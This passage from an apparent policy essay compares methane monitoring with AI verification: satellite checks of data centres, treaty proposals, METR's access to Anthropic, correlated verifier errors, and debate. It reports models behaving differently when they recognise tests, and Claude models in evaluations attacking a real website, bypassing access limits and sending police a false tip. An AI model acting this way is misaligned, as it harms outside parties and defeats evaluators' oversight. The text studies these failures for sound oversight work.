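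### Catching false statements and broken permits

Satellite images are more dependable for testing a specific statement, because the outsider knows where to look and what should be there. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published two such tests in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from 2025 to the end of 2026.

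The other test resembles a methane case. According to FAS, xAI could install 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and FAS counted 12 in an October image, fewer than the 15 that a new permit allowed.

This worked because everything needed for the accusation was public or visible. The turbines stood outdoors, the permit gave a number, and nobody doubted who ran the site. These conditions rarely hold for rules about AI training.

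### What the images leave out

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they don't show the number of chips, their type or the power consumption. FAS replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Both positions are reasonable, since FAS's claim is more modest than the one Heim and Pilz reject.

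| Question | What images can show | What else an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data centre here? | Usually, once somebody knows where to look | Permits, news reports |
| How much power can it use? | A good estimate, if the cooling is visible | Grid or utility records |
| Which chips does it hold? | Nothing direct | Sales records or an inspection |
| Who uses it? | Nothing | Rental contracts |
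| What is it training? | Nothing | The developer's logs or the model itself |

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations without prior approval. Epoch estimates that Horinger can do at most 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run at the limit would take 18 days, so the site could finish about 20 a year. It could also spend the whole year answering users' questions, which the treaty would allow. Power readings might help a little in telling the two apart, since a long training run probably draws steadier power than a service whose users sleep at night, but an operator can mix the two kinds of work.

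Identifying the responsible party is also harder at a data center than at an oil well. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists one owner of the chips, SpaceX's AI division, and three users: the owner, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. An inspector who had proof of an unlawful training run there would still have to find out which of the three ran it.

### Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

Researchers who want international limits on AI have therefore looked for evidence from inside the data centre. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a system in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector which training run produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales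 so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

Random sampling lets an inspector check a large site with few snapshots. If 5% of a site's chips are working on a banned run and the inspector examines snapshots from 60 chips chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of those chips is about 95%. The inspector doesn't need to examine all 113,000 chips at a place like Horinger. But if the operator runs the banned job on chips that the inspector doesn't know exist, the chance is zero however many snapshots the inspector takes, which is why Shavit's plan needs the sales records.

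*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods by how much cooperation they need and lists ways to evade each one. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers, need its consent. The rest depend on rules for chips, such as requiring them to report their location. In general, the methods that need the least cooperation reveal the least about what a data centre is computing.

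The most detailed proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which sets out six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker's group considers the layers largely independent. If three fully independent layers each missed 30% of violations, fewer than 3% of violations would escape all three.

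That independence is doubtful for the three layers that rely on people, because a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens all three. Baker's group acknowledges that many of the devices don't exist yet, or that nobody has tested them against a determined opponent. A methane regulator can test its satellites by releasing gas. In an equivalent test here, a team would try to hide a training run from the devices while inspectors looked for it. This would be worth doing long before any treaty depended on the result.

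### Self-reports compared with outside access

Without such a system, the public depends on what AI developers report and which outsiders they give access to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the sections on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR objected to its sample size, questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

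Anthropic's August report shows that a self-report can leave out uncertainty. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In it, the company said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An estimate that close to two, with that much uncertainty, can't support a firm "less than two", though the public statement wasn't false. A methane estimate of 95 kilograms an hour has the same weakness when used to show that emissions are below a threshold of 100.

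METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The outside evaluators could reach the second conclusion only because they had read the private version of Anthropic's report.

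METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that METR's researchers received the kind of system access that employees have. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

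Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, a real concern if faster AI progress is itself the danger.

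METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they rested on redacted evidence. Readers can tell how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence. The public part is the benchmark analysis, which found that scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR says the remaining evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might have read it differently, just as eight teams disagreed about the emission rates of the same methane plumes even though everybody could see their data.

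Access by invitation has other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

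Still, the outside access was worth having because it changed what the public knows about the August report. A regulator could improve on it by appointing a second reviewer, under the same duty of confidentiality, to read the redacted evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion. EPA already receives confidential business information from methane notifiers, so the arrangement wouldn't be new. It would also let the regulator, rather than the company, choose the reviewer.

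### When the verifier makes the same mistakes

Unlike a satellite and the methane plume it detects, two language models are usually similar, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. If one model wrongly classifies an action as allowed, the model checking it may make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Two models' errors were more alike if they shared a developer or a design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when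 they shared neither.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with oversight. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the paper proposes a score that removes this effect. If *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often they agree and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, the similarity is

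$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent, because both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Both are then wrong on 5% of the questions, so the second model repeats half of the first one's errors. In the earlier example of a regulator checking 10,000 firms, a second check that repeated half of the false flags left only a quarter of the flags correct.

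Goel's group found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models similar to it, even after accounting for accuracy. When they trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more if the two had different knowledge. Across many models, mistakes became more similar as capability increased. If that trend holds, the most capable verifier available will often be the one most likely to miss the mistakes of the most capable models.

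The case is weaker because both studies used models that are now well over a year old and relied mainly on exam questions. Some answer keys contain errors, and every good model will be marked wrong on those questions for the same correct answer, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. The overlap in errors could be smaller or larger in real compliance work than on exams, so a regulator would have to measure it for its own task.

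### When the model recognises a test

Methane drifts the same way whether or not a satellite is overhead, but an operator can time a release to avoid being seen. To do this, it has to know the satellite's schedule and risk its staff revealing the plan. An AI model could adjust its behaviour just by detecting that a task looks artificial, and researchers have found that some models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test.

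A clean test result can be very weak evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one ordinary task out of 1,000. Testers who run 3,000 realistic tasks have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and follows the rule in those, only 300 tests count, and the chance falls to 26%. The testers would need 30,000 tasks to get back to 95%, but they wouldn't know that, because they can't easily tell which tests the model recognised.

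Tests can also overstate the risk an AI model poses in ordinary use. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations of hacking ability in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do for a customer, though the company whose website was attacked was still harmed.

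### Late detection at Anthropic

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got past a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal, and it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

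In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide that described "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to police in Philadelphia and was marked as spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

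Two months is longer than the two and a half weeks or so in which a notice could reach an operator under the suspended American methane programme. The delay did little damage to the evidence, because Anthropic still had the transcript. But a model can repeat a mistake much faster than a person. If a model handled a million tasks a day and did something similar in one out of 100,000, there would be about 600 incidents in two months.

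The police also had the tip from the day it arrived, but they had no reason to connect it with an AI company, and the model had left the name and contact fields empty. If agents had to identify themselves when submitting forms to outside organisations, recipients could report problems, and detection wouldn't depend entirely on the developer searching its own records.

Those records are also hard to search. At one minute each, 481 million transcripts would take a person about 4,000 working years to read, so software must have done nearly all of the sorting. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million, it would produce about 480 false flags alongside a handful of real incidents, and reviewers could check them all in a few days. With a false positive rate of 1%, there would be 4.8 million false flags.

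Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Like shutting a well, this protects outsiders immediately and doesn't depend on detecting anything. But a test without the live web looks less like ordinary use, which may make it easier for a model to identify as a test.

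### Can AI verifiers be made reliable?

Researchers who are optimistic about AI verifiers accept that most of these problems are real but think good design can reduce them. Some remedies follow from the studies of shared errors. A regulator can measure how alike two models are before pairing them, and choose a slightly less accurate verifier that makes different mistakes. In the example with κ, replacing the second model with an unrelated one that is right only 85% of the time would cut the share of questions on which both are wrong from 5% to 1.5%.

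Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) also suggested, in *AI Safety via Debate*, that a weak judge could supervise stronger AI systems by listening to two of them argue, each trying to expose the other's errors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a stronger model argued for different answers to questions about a story, quoting the text, and judges who couldn't read the story chose between the answers. Weaker language models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

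Debate gives the accused side a chance to reply before the verdict, which firms named on a public methane map don't get. But a judge that is wrong in a quarter of cases is far too unreliable to support a penalty. The story also contained the answer to every question, and software could confirm that a quotation was genuine. If two models share a false belief, neither will challenge it.

A verifier often doesn't need to match the judgment of the model it checks. Judging whether an action was wise may take an expert, but a network log can record that a model contacted an outside website, whatever the model had inferred about its situation. An evaluation that is supposed to have no internet access should produce no outside traffic, so even one request reliably signals a problem. A simple monitor for such traffic would probably have exposed the configuration mistake in the hacking tests within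 minutes, with almost no false flags.

Logs of this kind cover actions that leave the system, such as submitting a form, paying a fee or uploading a file. They don't help when the possible violation is in the content of an answer, for example when a safety report omits an awkward result. The verifier then has to judge the text, so the regulator again needs a second model or a person with access to the original data.
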